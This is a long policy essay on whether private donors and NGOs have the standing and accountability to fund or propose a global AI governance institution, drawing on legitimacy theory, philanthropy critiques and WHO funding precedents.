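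Current AI has also helped build AI products. It worked with the Indian government's language unit to make Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI offline in 22 Indian languages. In July 2026 it released Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations, including Hugging Face and Mozilla, built in seven weeks. It has agreed to work with the Japanese company Sakana AI on open systems for Japanese and for languages that the big models cover poorly.

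Tisné chairs the board, according to his biography on geopolitique.eu. He is also chief executive of AI Collaborative, one of the core partners, and was France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the Paris summit. His connections probably helped bring the backers together, but they also make it harder for an outsider to tell whether a decision comes from the French government, a funder or Current AI itself.

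Galdon Clavell and Magaard count Current AI among the funders that do not require independent evaluation. But it has begun to fund tools for auditing AI, which it could use on its own grantees.

Current AI's slow start weakens the argument that private donors can act quickly. Donors can announce a sum in a day, but they still need time to hire staff, set rules for grants and find people worth funding. An institution for 50 to 60 experts would have needed at least some of that time, though a single donor with one plan might have moved faster than a coalition of governments, foundations and companies.

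### What private money can start, and what needs a state

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies by the seven functions such a body could serve. The table uses these functions and separates work that anyone with money and expertise can begin from work that depends on legal power.

| Function | What donors can start | What needs a state |
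|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Reviews of evidence, forecasts, public records of incidents | Obtaining data that companies refuse to share |
| Building political consensus | Meetings, draft declarations | Committing a government to the text |
| Coordinating rules | Advice to regulators, model laws, draft standards | Making a standard compulsory |
| Enforcing limits | Inspection tools, inspections that companies invite | Compulsory inspection, licences, sanctions |
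| Handling emergencies | Exercises, contact lists, technical teams | Ordering a developer to shut a system down |
| Joint research | Grants, laboratories, small shared clusters | Little, unless the work needs restricted chips or data |
| Sharing benefits | Open models, datasets, training | Taxes or other compulsory contributions |

Donors can start something under every heading, but their role in enforcement depends on the consent of those they want to restrain. A private team can inspect a data centre if the owner lets it in, just as American seismologists worked near the Soviet test site because the Soviet government allowed it. But the owner can end the visit if the inspectors find something awkward. The IAEA's inspectors have a stronger position because states have accepted them by treaty, and the agency can report to the UN Security Council any state that shuts them out.

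Much the same applies to incident reports. A non-profit already runs the AI Incident Database, which collects public accounts of harm from AI. The non-profit can record what journalists and victims find out, but it cannot make a developer disclose a failure that nobody outside the company has noticed.

Private bodies can sometimes impose a rule by controlling something that others need. In 2005, medical journal editors refused to publish clinical trials unless the researchers had registered them. Registrations in the main American database tripled within two years, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard report. They also cite the Equator Principles, under which banks have since 2003 required borrowers to assess the environmental and social effects of large projects.

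Foundations could use their grants in the same way, but this would affect only people who need the grants, and a frontier developer with billions of dollars from investors doesn't need them. Its cloud providers, insurers and largest customers have more influence over it, and some of them invest in it or compete with it.

States can also make private rules binding. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private organisation, writes accounting rules that more than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use. The licensing standard that Harris and Deb wanted could become binding in the same way. Governments adopted common accounting rules partly because investors wanted to compare companies across borders. A licence for AI models would need similar demand, perhaps from customers who wanted proof that a model was safe.

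The International Committee of the Red Cross gained more authority than either of these. Five citizens of Geneva founded it in 1863, and eighteen months later twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention, on the care of wounded soldiers. The committee's delegates visited prisoners of war when governments let them, but had no treaty right to do so until 1949. A private body can therefore become an inspector, but states granted the committee this right only after two world wars, when it had built up a record over 86 years.

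### Does an interim body speed up the official one?

Harris and Deb expect their institution to make an official one easier to create. Governments would see a working example and could take over trained staff, tested procedures and a list of mistakes to avoid. But a private body could also make an official one less likely. Ministers could point to it as proof that somebody is dealing with the problem, and donors who had paid for it might have nothing left for a successor.

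The UN and nuclear precedents give some support to the hopeful view. Turner's foundation did not stop Congress from paying the American arrears, and Buffett's $50 million drew $100 million from states. But in both cases governments had their own reasons to pay. Congress had won a lower American share of the UN budget, and the United States wanted fewer countries to enrich uranium.

The UN's advisory body on AI is the closest parallel to an interim institution. Within a year of its launch, governments decided to create the panel and the dialogue. But the Secretary-General had convened the advisory body, so diplomats knew from the start who would receive its advice. A senior UN official commented on Harris and Deb's paper, but the UN had not committed to accepting the institution.

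The history of the UN Panel is more ambiguous. According to *International AI Institutions*, the panel that France and Canada planned in 2018 became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser group of governments and experts that started in 2020. The UN Panel followed five years later. The partnership may have sustained interest in a panel, or let governments feel they had already acted. It did not prevent the stronger body, which was created only after ChatGPT made ministers pay attention.

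Competition for money and people is a more immediate danger than complacency. Current AI and the UN's new Global Fund for AI both aim to widen access to AI, and both depend on voluntary gifts. The French government, the MacArthur Foundation and Google cannot give the same money to both. No donor is publicly known to have turned down the UN because of an earlier gift to Current AI, but the UN's fund is too new for much evidence to exist.

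Staff may be even scarcer. A team of 50 to 60 experts would be larger than most national AI safety institutes and would recruit from the same small group of people. If ten of them left government institutes, the new body would reduce the capacity it was supposed to build. Secondments would cause less harm, since the experts would return to their governments after a year or two knowing more about how other countries regulate.

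A donor could reduce these risks by agreeing with a group of governments, before spending most of the money, on who would take over the staff, when, and who would pay them afterwards. The likely candidates to take over will meet at the second session of the Global Dialogue in May 2027. If none of them will agree, the donor could still pay for advice to regulators and for work on standards. Existing organisations do both, so neither would require a new institution.

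## What entitles a donor or an NGO to propose a global institution?

Harris and Deb accept that a donor-founded AI body would eventually need "a democratic mandate", but they do not say how much it could do before it had one. The answer depends on the activity, because advising a parliament intrudes on other people much less than inspecting their data centres does.

### Proposing, funding, deciding and enforcing

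Bill Gates needed no one's permission to publish his essay calling for a global AI body, because it changed no one's rights or duties and any government can ignore it. A pensioner in Lagos is just as free to write to a newspaper, though Gates is more likely to get a hearing.

Diplomats can only choose among drafts that someone has had time to write, so a donor who funds one group of drafters and turns down another narrows the choice before any government sees it. *Two Faces of Power* (1962), by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, argues that people exercise power when they keep an option from coming to a vote, as well as when they win one. Donors do not need public approval for each grant, but they should be able to explain which options they left out.

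Deciding means choosing a rule that others must follow, and enforcing means penalizing those who break it. Both require authority from the people the rule binds, or from someone entitled to act for them. Enforcement also needs safeguards such as a right of appeal, because an inspector's mistake can ruin an innocent company.

A donor can move from funding to deciding without any formal change. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings gives an American example in an interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics (*Emma Saunders-Hastings*, 2022). The Gates Foundation offered money to states applying for federal education grants if they could show that their plans matched the foundation's priorities for schools. Nobody took a bribe, and the officials presumably wanted more money for their pupils, but the foundation had helped to set public policy by making an offer they found hard to turn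 down.

A foundation could do the same with AI. Suppose it offered a small country's digital ministry $20 million to adopt a licensing standard the foundation had paid for. If the ministry had almost no other money for AI, the foundation would have come close to writing the country's law.

### When does an institution have the right to rule?

Political scientists often judge legitimacy by three standards. Fritz Scharpf distinguished inputs, meaning who had a say, from outputs, meaning how well the results serve people. Vivien Schmidt later added a third standard, whether officials follow fair and open procedures. A parliament relies mainly on inputs, a court on procedure and a central bank on results, although an elected legislature usually set up the bank and chose its goals.

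A donor-founded AI body would start with almost no input from those it affects, so its founders would be tempted to justify its authority by its results. But nobody can judge the results until the body has been working for some time, and people disagree about what a good result would be. A rule that delayed a dangerous model might also delay a useful drug. Somebody has to decide how to weigh safety against such benefits, and technical skill does not entitle the staff to make that choice for everyone.

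*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) offers a standard that combines all three. It defines legitimacy as the right to rule. An institution has this right if its officials are justified in making rules and trying to get others to comply, and if the people under those rules have a reason to respect them that does not depend on liking each one. Club members have such a reason because they agreed to follow the club's rules. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish legitimacy from popularity, since people can mistakenly believe that an institution has the right to rule.

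They reject three simpler standards. The first is the consent of states, the usual standard in international law. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give those governments a veto. The second, the consent of democratic states, is better but not enough. A weak democracy may join the World Trade Organization only because staying out would do it too much harm. Democratic governments also answer only to their own citizens, though their decisions affect foreigners too. The third, a world democracy, would solve that problem, but there is no global electorate and little sign of a global public that wants one.

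Their own standard has several parts, and an institution's claim grows stronger with each part it satisfies. The standard requires less than full justice, because people who insisted on a perfectly just institution would never get one that could make the world fairer. The table applies the standard to the interim institution that Harris and Deb proposed.

| Criterion | Question to answer | The proposed interim institution |
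|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | Does it avoid persistent violations of basic human rights? | Probably, if it can turn governments away. It would help lawmakers anywhere in the world, and a tool that finds disinformation can also help a censor |
| Comparative benefit | Could a feasible alternative do the job much better? | Plausible in 2024, but the answer changes as government institutes and UN bodies grow |
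| Institutional integrity | Does its conduct match its stated aims and procedures? | Unknown until it runs. Handing itself over after three years would be the main test |
| Broad transparency | Can outsiders learn enough to challenge its goals as well as its performance? | Partly. It would share its work and record its failures, but has no stated duty to answer critics |
| Consent of democratic states | Do democracies that respect rights continue to agree to it? | None had agreed when Harris and Deb wrote |

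An institution that ruled would need the consent missing from the last row, but this one would begin by giving advice. If Kenya's parliament asked for help and then adopted the licensing standard, Kenyan voters could blame their own politicians for the result. But if the world's large cloud companies agreed to rent computing power only to developers the institution licensed, a developer in Nairobi would face a binding rule that no parliament had passed. The institution would then be ruling, even though its founders had set it up only to advise, and it would need the continuing approval of elected governments before it went any further.

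Transparency is especially important in this standard because outsiders can check it more easily than the other requirements. Few people could tell whether an AI body had reduced the risk of an accident, but many could tell if it refused to publish its reasons for licensing one model and rejecting another. Buchanan and Keohane would treat persistent refusals as grounds to presume that the body is illegitimate.

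### Whom do campaigners represent?

After the 1997 landmine treaty, many activists and lawyers said that NGOs had made international law more democratic by pressing for it from below. At the signing ceremony, the campaign's coordinator, Jody Williams, told the NGOs that together "we are a superpower" (Prospect, *The backlash against NGOs*). The law professor Kenneth Anderson disagreed, arguing in *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines* (2000) that the treaty had strengthened a transnational elite at the expense of real democracy, which he thought could only be local.

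Anderson returned to the subject in Opinio Juris' *Transnational NGOs, Accountability and Representation, and Global Governance* (2009). He wrote that international NGOs had claimed to represent the peoples of the world, who had no practical way to control them or even to comment. UN officials still had a reason to accept the claim, because consulting NGOs makes an organisation without voters look more representative. The NGOs gain access and recognition in return.

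Steve Charnovitz, another legal scholar, had asked why lobbying a group of governments should be worse for democracy than lobbying one. Anderson answered that an NGO lobbying its own government has to contend with voters, who can show at the polls that it speaks for few people. The UN has its own staff and interests but no electorate, so an NGO that lobbies it never faces that test.

A campaign's size does not answer the objection. *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, an article on the Nobel Prize website, reports that the campaign grew to more than 1,200 organisations in 80 countries, but this does not show that anybody in a mined village chose them. J. Marshall Beier, who studied the clearance work that followed, was concerned about how voices from the worst-affected areas fared, and warned that seeing the campaign as "global civil society" could hide such ethical problems. AI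 campaigners have even less support. The 71,000 people who signed the statement against superintelligence are fewer than one in every 100,000 people alive.

Anderson's argument is convincing against any NGO that asks for a vote in an AI institution on the ground that it speaks for humanity, but much weaker against one that offers evidence. The accuracy of what a surgeon tells a minister about mine injuries does not depend on whom she represents, and the same is true of an engineer's explanation of how to count chips. The argument also does not undermine the landmine treaty itself, because governments signed it and many needed their parliaments' approval to ratify it. And if democracy is possible only locally, as Anderson thinks, the argument applies to the diplomats negotiating a treaty as well as to the NGOs lobbying them.

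Some NGOs do want to speak for other people. The political theorist Laura Montanaro sets out when they may do so in a 2012 article and her book *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2017). One of her examples is the singer Bono, who said he represented Africans with no voice and admitted that they had not asked him to. Because elections leave many people out, Montanaro thinks a self-appointed representative can be democratically legitimate. It must give a political presence to people whom a decision affects and who would otherwise have none. Those people must also have some way to authorise the representative and hold it to account, for instance by joining, voting on its positions, or disowning it in public.

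Problems arise when one group has this power and another lives with the consequences. For example, an NGO may claim to speak for farmers in Malawi while being highly responsive to its donors in California. On Montanaro's account, it represents the donors rather than the farmers.

The landmine campaign partly met her test. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, accepted its Nobel medal, and survivors like him spoke to governments throughout the campaign. They gave mine victims a presence, but most victims could not choose or remove the campaign's leaders.

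For AI, the test is easiest to apply to people with a shared and specific interest. In Nairobi in May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated content or labelled data for contractors of large technology companies decided to form a union. A union whose members elect its officers has better credentials than any foundation to speak for them on pay and the distress the work causes, but it would have no special authority on how much computation a training run may use.

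Extinction is the hard case for Montanaro's approach because the risk, if real, affects everyone alive and everyone who might be born later, and no organisation can get authorisation from all of them. An NGO such as ControlAI or MIRI therefore cannot claim to represent the people it wants to save. It has to argue that the danger exists and let elected politicians decide whether they believe it, which is roughly what ControlAI does when it asks legislators for meetings.

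### Who speaks for poorer countries?

Most organisations in this field have their offices in North America or Europe. *Towards a democratic multilateralism*, a report by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, finds that international bodies tend to consult larger, wealthier or less critical groups, and that those with access are reluctant to share it. It also finds that there are no truly global mass organisations of citizens to balance the institutions governments own. A London NGO with a staff member in Geneva can therefore end up describing Ghana's needs to diplomats from other countries.

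Poorer countries already have fewer binding AI rules of their own. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 countries and jurisdictions and checked how many of the policy areas in each government's AI framework were covered by a binding rule. In the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, binding rules covered 22 per cent of these areas, compared with 58 per cent in richer countries. Evidence that governments had put their frameworks into practice was also scarcer in the South, at 45 per cent of cases against 55 per cent worldwide.

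People usually attribute the gap to a lack of skills, and Harris and Deb's offer of lawyers, engineers and translators fits that explanation. Vilas Dhar, the McGovern Foundation's president, disputes it in a foreword to the index. He notes that Peru has written one of the most comprehensive AI laws in the South, and that Uruguay has given platform workers the right to organise against the systems that manage them. He argues that these countries lack bargaining power because they depend on technology they cannot yet replace. If he is right, expert advice will help a parliament write a better law but won't help it make a foreign developer obey. Several countries negotiating together might do more to secure compliance.

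Saunders-Hastings also worries about giving across borders. She thinks the donor's relationship with the recipients matters less than the gift's effect on politics inside their country. If a foreign-funded team drafts a country's AI law, and the law later lets a hospital's faulty system go unchecked, patients may not know whom to blame, because the minister can point to experts who have since left. A government that comes to rely on outside drafters may also never build a department that its own parliament can question.

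Her account of paternalism helps to distinguish acceptable help from unacceptable help. She defines paternalism as trying to influence people for their own good in a way that treats their judgement as inferior. A donor can do this without force, by offering money. But she accepts some giving in kind, such as giving vaccines where cash would not buy them. Advice on testing frontier models could be acceptable for the same reason, since few small countries could hire it at any price. Help in kind becomes paternalistic if a government asks for help with crop forecasts and the donor instead supplies help with licensing models because it thinks it knows better.

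The complaint about rich-country organisations is strongest against donors who decide for poorer countries or make their funding conditional on a policy. It is weaker against proposals, which Ghana's government can reject as easily as Norway's. Deferring to governments instead may not give people better representation, because an autocrat's ambassador may have less claim to speak for the country's people than a foreign human rights group does. The global South also has no single view of AI. A country that hopes to host data centres and one whose call-centre workers fear for their jobs may want opposite policies.

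The complaint also doesn't show that rich countries should stop funding work abroad. The organisation behind the index is in South Africa, and it worked with partners in the Caribbean, Latin America, Asia, the Middle East and elsewhere. Canadian and British public money paid for much of the work. Researchers in the regions concerned gathered the evidence, and they were better placed to do so than a think tank in Washington.

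People outside the countries that build frontier AI also have a claim to a say in how it is governed. Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, can vote for politicians who would regulate the AI companies in California, but a translator in Manila who may lose her work to those companies cannot. Many advocates of democracy think everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so this principle would require almost everybody to vote on almost everything.

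The principle is therefore unworkable as a rule about who votes, but it is much more persuasive as a reason to give the translator a hearing. Buchanan and Keohane count the neglect of foreigners as a flaw that a global institution should correct. The claim to be heard is hers, however, so it gives a donor a reason to help Filipino workers make their own case but does not make the donor their spokesman.

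### How much of a private gift is private?

Rob Reich, the Stanford theorist who questioned the forecasts of new AI money, objects to large-scale philanthropy itself. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review he calls it a plutocratic element in a democracy, a form of rule by the wealthy. Customers can abandon a company and voters can remove a politician, but nobody can "unelect" Bill and Melinda Gates. John D. Rockefeller faced similar objections when he sought a federal charter for his foundation and met fierce opposition in Congress. In 1916 the future Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis told a Senate committee that the foundation was inconsistent with democratic aspirations.

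Reich adds that the public pays for part of the gift, because American donors can deduct what they give from their taxable income. If someone with an income of $40 million gives $10 million in cash to a charity that is designing a global AI institution, the first $200,000 (0.5 per cent of income) earns no deduction under the rules in force since January 2026. For a donor in the top bracket, each dollar of the remaining $9.8 million reduces federal tax by 35 cents, a total saving of $3.43 million. The gift therefore costs the donor $6.57 million.

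Giving shares can save a donor more tax than giving cash. If a company's founder holds shares that cost almost nothing, selling $10 million of them would incur about $2.4 million in federal tax. Donating the shares avoids that tax and still earns the deduction, which raises the lost revenue to about $5.8 million, more than half the gift. The founder saves the extra amount only if they would otherwise have sold the shares, because American law cancels the tax on the gain when the owner dies.

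Someone on $31,000 a year who gives $1,000 saves about $120 in tax. When Reich wrote, most people on such incomes saved nothing, because only taxpayers who itemized their deductions could claim for gifts. Congress has since let the others deduct up to $1,000. The wealthy donor still gets almost three times as much public money per dollar given, and chooses where it goes.

This argument is weaker for the richest donors. US law limits deductions to a share of each year's income, and some billionaires give away far more than they earn. Warren Buffett said in 2021 that his gifts of shares had saved him about 40 cents in tax for every $1,000 he gave. The subsidy also supports charities whether they oppose or promote AI regulation. It gives American taxpayers, who pay for it, a claim on how their law treats donors, but it gives Kenyans no such claim.

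Reich accepts that the rich would have outsized power even without a tax break. Saunders-Hastings's book makes a similar point about wealthy people who don't need to corrupt the political process because they can "bypass it altogether" (quoted in Reckhow 2023, *Emma Saunders-Hastings*). Harris and Deb share some of this concern and write that decisions about technology should not rest with a few corporations, governments or wealthy people, but their plan would let one wealthy person decide whether the institution existed.

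Saunders-Hastings suggests giving the charitable tax deduction only to donors who attach no conditions to their gifts. That would stop a donor from dictating a charity's position on, say, open models. For a global AI body, it would solve only half the problem, because control would pass to the body's staff, whom the people affected did not choose either. Reckhow finds it hard to see a practical way forward in Saunders-Hastings's book, since it relies on donors to restrain themselves and on charities to refuse money they need.

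### The case for paying for experiments

Reich does not want to abolish foundations. In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, he argues that they can redeem themselves by paying for experiments. An elected official who spends public money on a scheme that fails may lose office, and a company needs to show a return. A foundation's lack of accountability makes it suspect, but also lets it wait decades for results, survive many failures, and try things that governments and companies avoid.

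Reich's condition is that a foundation should serve democratic government by testing ideas and then letting the public decide whether to take them over. His model is Andrew Carnegie, who helped to build more than 1,500 American public libraries between 1911 and 1917. Towns had to contribute public money each year, usually 10 per cent of the grant. When Carnegie's programme ended, citizens wanted the libraries enough to pay for them.

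Some AI work fits this model well. A device that counts chips without revealing what they compute has few commercial buyers unless a treaty requires it, and a government that opposes treaties is unlikely to pay for it. Donors can fund five designs and accept that four will fail. If states later want inspections, they can choose whether to adopt the design that worked.

Reich's defence of foundations fits a global institution less well than a Carnegie library. A town could try a library, compare it with a neighbouring town's and close it. The world would probably have only one AI licensing body at a time, so nobody could compare it with a rival, and companies would reorganise their business around it within a few years, making it harder to close. Town councils could also take over the libraries' bills, whereas a global body has no taxpayers to fund it. Harris and Deb want donors to act because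 they can move quickly, but Reich defends foundations because they can be patient. Speed may be valuable in a crisis, but it leaves less time for the public trial on which Reich's defence depends.

Foundations may also take fewer risks than the theory requires. Reich himself cites Gara LaMarche, who spent more than 15 years at two of the largest and found them risk-averse. Dhar makes a related criticism about AI in his foreword. Governments in 106 of the 135 countries had active work on AI literacy, but only 28 had built independent oversight bodies. He thinks funders share the blame because they preferred work that is easy to measure and that few people oppose.

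Experiments can be funded without leaving the choice to the rich. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to Reich, proposes that governments tax philanthropists more and award the proceeds in blocks of $10 million or $50 million to ideas from anyone, with a jury or a lottery picking the winners. A jury of citizens from thirty countries could choose among designs for an AI institution in the same way. No government is likely to pay for that soon, but a donor could voluntarily let such a jury choose, and refusing would show how much the donor valued control.

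### Do states and companies have a better mandate?

Donors often reply that the companies and governments now making decisions about AI don't represent everyone affected either. A company that releases a powerful model makes a decision for billions of people without asking them. The Chinese government faces no competitive elections, and the American government answers only to Americans. While Washington and Beijing have not agreed on limits, company boards settle many questions that a treaty might cover. On this view, a donor who tries to break the deadlock takes no decisions away from the public, because the public was not making them.

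The reply is right that inaction has consequences and that people are responsible for it. It also fits the comparative part of Buchanan and Keohane's standard, under which critics should judge an institution against the real alternatives. If companies would otherwise keep their failures secret, a donor-funded incident register can be worth having even if its origins are imperfect.

But one party's lack of a mandate cannot give a mandate to another. If a ship's captain has seized command illegally, a wealthy passenger does not become captain. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for the related error of assuming that an institution has a duty to act merely because it has the money and nobody else is acting. Donors can make the same mistake about their rights by assuming that being able to pay for a global regulator entitles them to run one.

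The deadlock also results partly from democratic choice. American voters elected a president who rejects global regulation of AI, and Americans who disagree can campaign against him. A donor who helped impose an international rule on American companies despite his refusal would be overriding the only electorate with real power over frontier AI.

Defenders of global rules can find an answer in Buchanan and Keohane, who do not give every democracy a veto. They argue that a body set up to restrain unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy just because a democracy waging one objected. MIRI's researchers might say the same of a democracy whose companies are building something that could kill everyone. The parallel depends on whether those companies are in fact endangering foreigners to that degree. Many informed people deny it, and a donor who is convinced of it is only one party to the dispute.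 So the argument might justify willing states in acting without Washington after they have decided for themselves how serious the danger is, but it does not give that decision to the donor.

### What if states can refuse?

Nobody needs a mandate to make a proposal that governments are free to reject. The five citizens of Geneva who founded the Red Cross committee in 1863 had no mandate, and a rule against unauthorised proposals would have silenced them as well as Gates. It would also restrict people without power the most, since ministers and large companies can always find someone authorised to speak for them.

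A state is free to refuse, however, only if it can do so without losing much. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that weak democracies have this freedom with the World Trade Organization, and the same doubt applies to AI. Gates's call leaves states free to refuse, because a country that ignores it is no worse off than before. The draft treaty from Cass-Beggs and colleagues would deny non-members the computing power needed for dangerous models. That might be a sensible precaution, but it would make joining close to compulsory for a small country.

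MIRI's draft goes further, allowing members to use force, as a last resort, against a state that never signed. MIRI needs no mandate to publish it, because publication binds nobody, but governments that adopted it would need a very strong mandate, since they would be claiming authority over countries that had refused to join.

Governments should also be able to change a proposal, not just accept or reject it. If a donor will pay for an institution only if states adopt its charter unaltered, states can legally refuse, but in practice they are under pressure to accept, especially if the offer expires in six months. Buffett's matching condition for the nuclear fuel bank was easier to defend because the International Atomic Energy Agency's board still had to approve the arrangements.

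Consent should be renewable too. An institution that was optional when it opened may be hard to leave ten years later, once insurers and customers expect its certificate. If its charter expired unless member governments renewed it every five years, they would keep a meaningful chance to refuse, and the staff would have to persuade a new set of ministers each time.

A government's right to refuse does not fully protect its people. A minister may accept a donor's scheme because it pays for a new department, without telling parliament what the country has promised. Donors could reduce that risk by publishing the offer and waiting for a public debate before paying anything. They could also fund a team in Nairobi or Jakarta to write a rival draft for about $300,000, the size of the grant to CIGI's risk initiative. The terms of the grant could leave the team free to conclude that the world does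 not need a new institution.

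## To whom do donors and NGOs answer, and does their money bend the agenda?

No rule requires donors to publish an offer before paying a government, or to fund a rival draft, and donors who do neither will rarely suffer for it. Grant and Keohane (2004), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, call an actor accountable when others have the right to hold it to a set of standards, judge how well it has met them, and impose sanctions if it has failed. Under this definition, criticism alone does not make a donor accountable. Gates can ignore Etzioni's objections to his August essay because Etzioni cannot penalise him.

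People disagree about who should have the right to hold an actor to account. Some say it belongs to those who entrusted the actor with power, and others say it belongs to those its decisions affect. The World Bank, for example, can answer to the governments that fund it or to the poor people who live with its projects. A foundation answers to neither group, because nobody delegated its power (the money was the donor's own) and the people its grants affect have no vote.

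### Seven ways to hold someone to account

Grant and Keohane identify seven kinds of accountability in world politics. The table applies them to the actors in AI governance.

| Kind | Foundation | Grant-funded NGO | Great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: superiors discipline subordinates | Binds the staff, not the donor | Binds the staff; a board can dismiss the director | Binds officials, not the state |
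| Supervisory: one organisation oversees another | None unless the foundation agrees to it | Little beyond reports to funders | Almost none outside trade |
| Fiscal: funders withhold money | None once it has an endowment | Strong | None from abroad |
| Legal: courts enforce rules | Tax and charity law | Tax and charity law, and lawsuits | Mainly its own courts |
| Market: investors and customers go elsewhere | None | Competition for donors | Slight |
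| Peer: similar bodies stop cooperating | Other funders can decline joint projects | Partners can stop sharing information | Allies can withhold help |
| Reputational: the public thinks less of it | Depends on how much the donor cares | Strong, since access depends on credibility | Weak if voters at home approve |

The strongest sanction on an NGO therefore comes from its donors, who face few sanctions themselves. American law requires a private foundation to spend about 5 per cent of its assets a year, list its grants in a public tax return and avoid enriching insiders. Regulators can use these rules against a dishonest foundation, but not against one that merely spends its money foolishly. Donors can also avoid some of the disclosure by giving through an ordinary company or a donor-advised fund. The donor often chooses a foundation's trustees, and the Gates Foundation had no trustees from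 outside its circle of donors until 2022.

Reputation restrains NGOs, but it can work slowly. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, and said it contained 5,000 tonnes of oil. Greenpeace later admitted this was far too high, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's much lower figure. By then Shell had dropped the plan. Groups that warn of extinction are even harder to check, because they give no date by which their warning could be proved wrong.

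The United States and China escape most of these sanctions too, and foreigners who object to their AI policies have to rely on bad publicity and pressure from allies.

### Three different charges

Critics of donor money often conflate three claims: that donors buy conclusions, that they choose who is heard, and that they amplify views people already hold.

A donor has bought a conclusion if the recipient would not have stated it without the money. To show this, a critic needs a change of position after a grant, a draft that the donor altered, or a consistent difference between the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers who study the same question. Medicine has evidence of such a difference. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, which assesses medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely to reach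 favourable conclusions than other studies. AI policy has no comparable body of research, partly because think tanks seldom study exactly the same question.

Donors can shape the agenda without changing anyone's mind, by funding people who already agree with them. Officials then hear from these people because they can afford to attend the meetings. Testing this claim requires comparing successful grant applicants with rejected ones to see who later got meetings, jobs or citations, but public grant lists name only the successful applicants.

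Donors amplify a view when their money helps people who already hold it reach a larger audience. To show this, a researcher would need a record of those people's views before the grant and evidence that similar people without funding got less attention. Amplifying a sincere view is ordinary campaigning and doesn't corrupt research the way paying for a conclusion does. It can still shift an agenda, though, because ministers have limited time.

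### What earmarking did to the WHO

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the best-studied case of donors' influence on an international body. It can spend its member states' dues as it sees fit, but donors earmark most of the voluntary contributions it receives for specific purposes they choose.

In the 1970s, member states' dues made up three-quarters of the WHO's income. Member states froze dues in real terms in the early 1980s and stopped raising them for inflation in 1993. *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023) reports that voluntary contributions rose from 75 per cent of the budget in 2010–11 to 88 per cent in 2020–21. Donors specified the purpose of about nine-tenths of this money in both periods.

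The Gates Foundation gave the WHO $531 million in 2018–19, second only to the United States, which gave $893 million including its dues. The foundation's full contribution was larger because it also funds bodies, such as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, that give money to the WHO.

The Gates Foundation's polio funding amplified a priority that governments already had, so it is hard to say whether the money changed the agenda. The WHO's member states set the goal of eradication in 1988, before the foundation existed. The political scientist Jeremy Shiffman calculated that between 1996 and 2003 major donors gave almost $2,500 for each year of healthy life lost to polio, compared with 58 cents for each year lost to acute respiratory infections. In 2020 the foundation supplied about 35 per cent of the global eradication programme's budget, according to *Leveraging global investments for polio eradication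 to strengthen health systems’ resilience*.

Noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease, received much less, 1.84 per cent of the Gates Foundation's health funding in 2019, according to *An analysis of policy and funding priorities of global actors*. Other funders neglected these diseases too. Even that small share made the foundation the largest funder in the review, with about a tenth of the money for these diseases in poorer countries.

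The closest thing to a test of whether donors influence the agenda is a comparison of what the WHO funds from members' dues and from voluntary contributions. *One step forward, one step sideways?* (2010) reports that WHO spending in Africa and the Western Pacific favoured infectious diseases more than the burden of illness justified, and that this bias was stronger in spending from voluntary contributions. The organisation and the regions were the same, so the difference probably reflects donors' preferences. Most of those donors were governments, however. Philanthropies gave 24 per cent of voluntary contributions in 2016 and 17 per cent in 2020, so earmarking is mainly a government practice, though the Gates Foundation does it too.

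Earmarking also makes the WHO harder to run. In 2021 it signed 1,300 agreements for voluntary contributions. During the pandemic donors gave about $2.2 billion more than the approved budget for 2020–21, and none of the extra money went to the WHO's core programmes.

These studies follow budgets, so they cannot show whether donors bought scientific findings. In *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era*, M'ikanatha and Welliver describe political pressure on the WHO's advice, but the pressure came from member states that gave large sums and opposed guidelines on sugar, tobacco and breast-milk substitutes.

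Donors can also influence the governments that fund the WHO. *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* examined 261 grants, worth over $400 million, that the foundation made for advocacy and policy in Britain, Germany and France between 2007 and 2024. In each country the foundation seems to favour one main NGO, such as Save the Children in Britain, with larger and longer grants. People interviewed in Germany for *Private capital in a public field* said that funding largely determined who dealt with whom. Interviews record impressions, but together with the grants they are reasonable evidence that donors' money influences which groups are heard.

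### The fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that the three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI each had a fellow handling AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing for AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay for such staff. Critics told Politico that the network of fellows was steering Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrain companies now.

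The Horizon Institute denied that its donors set the agenda for the fellows it places. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Open Philanthropy had a "hands-off relationship" with the programme and that Horizon took no policy positions. Fellows and their host offices decide what to work on, and Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes.

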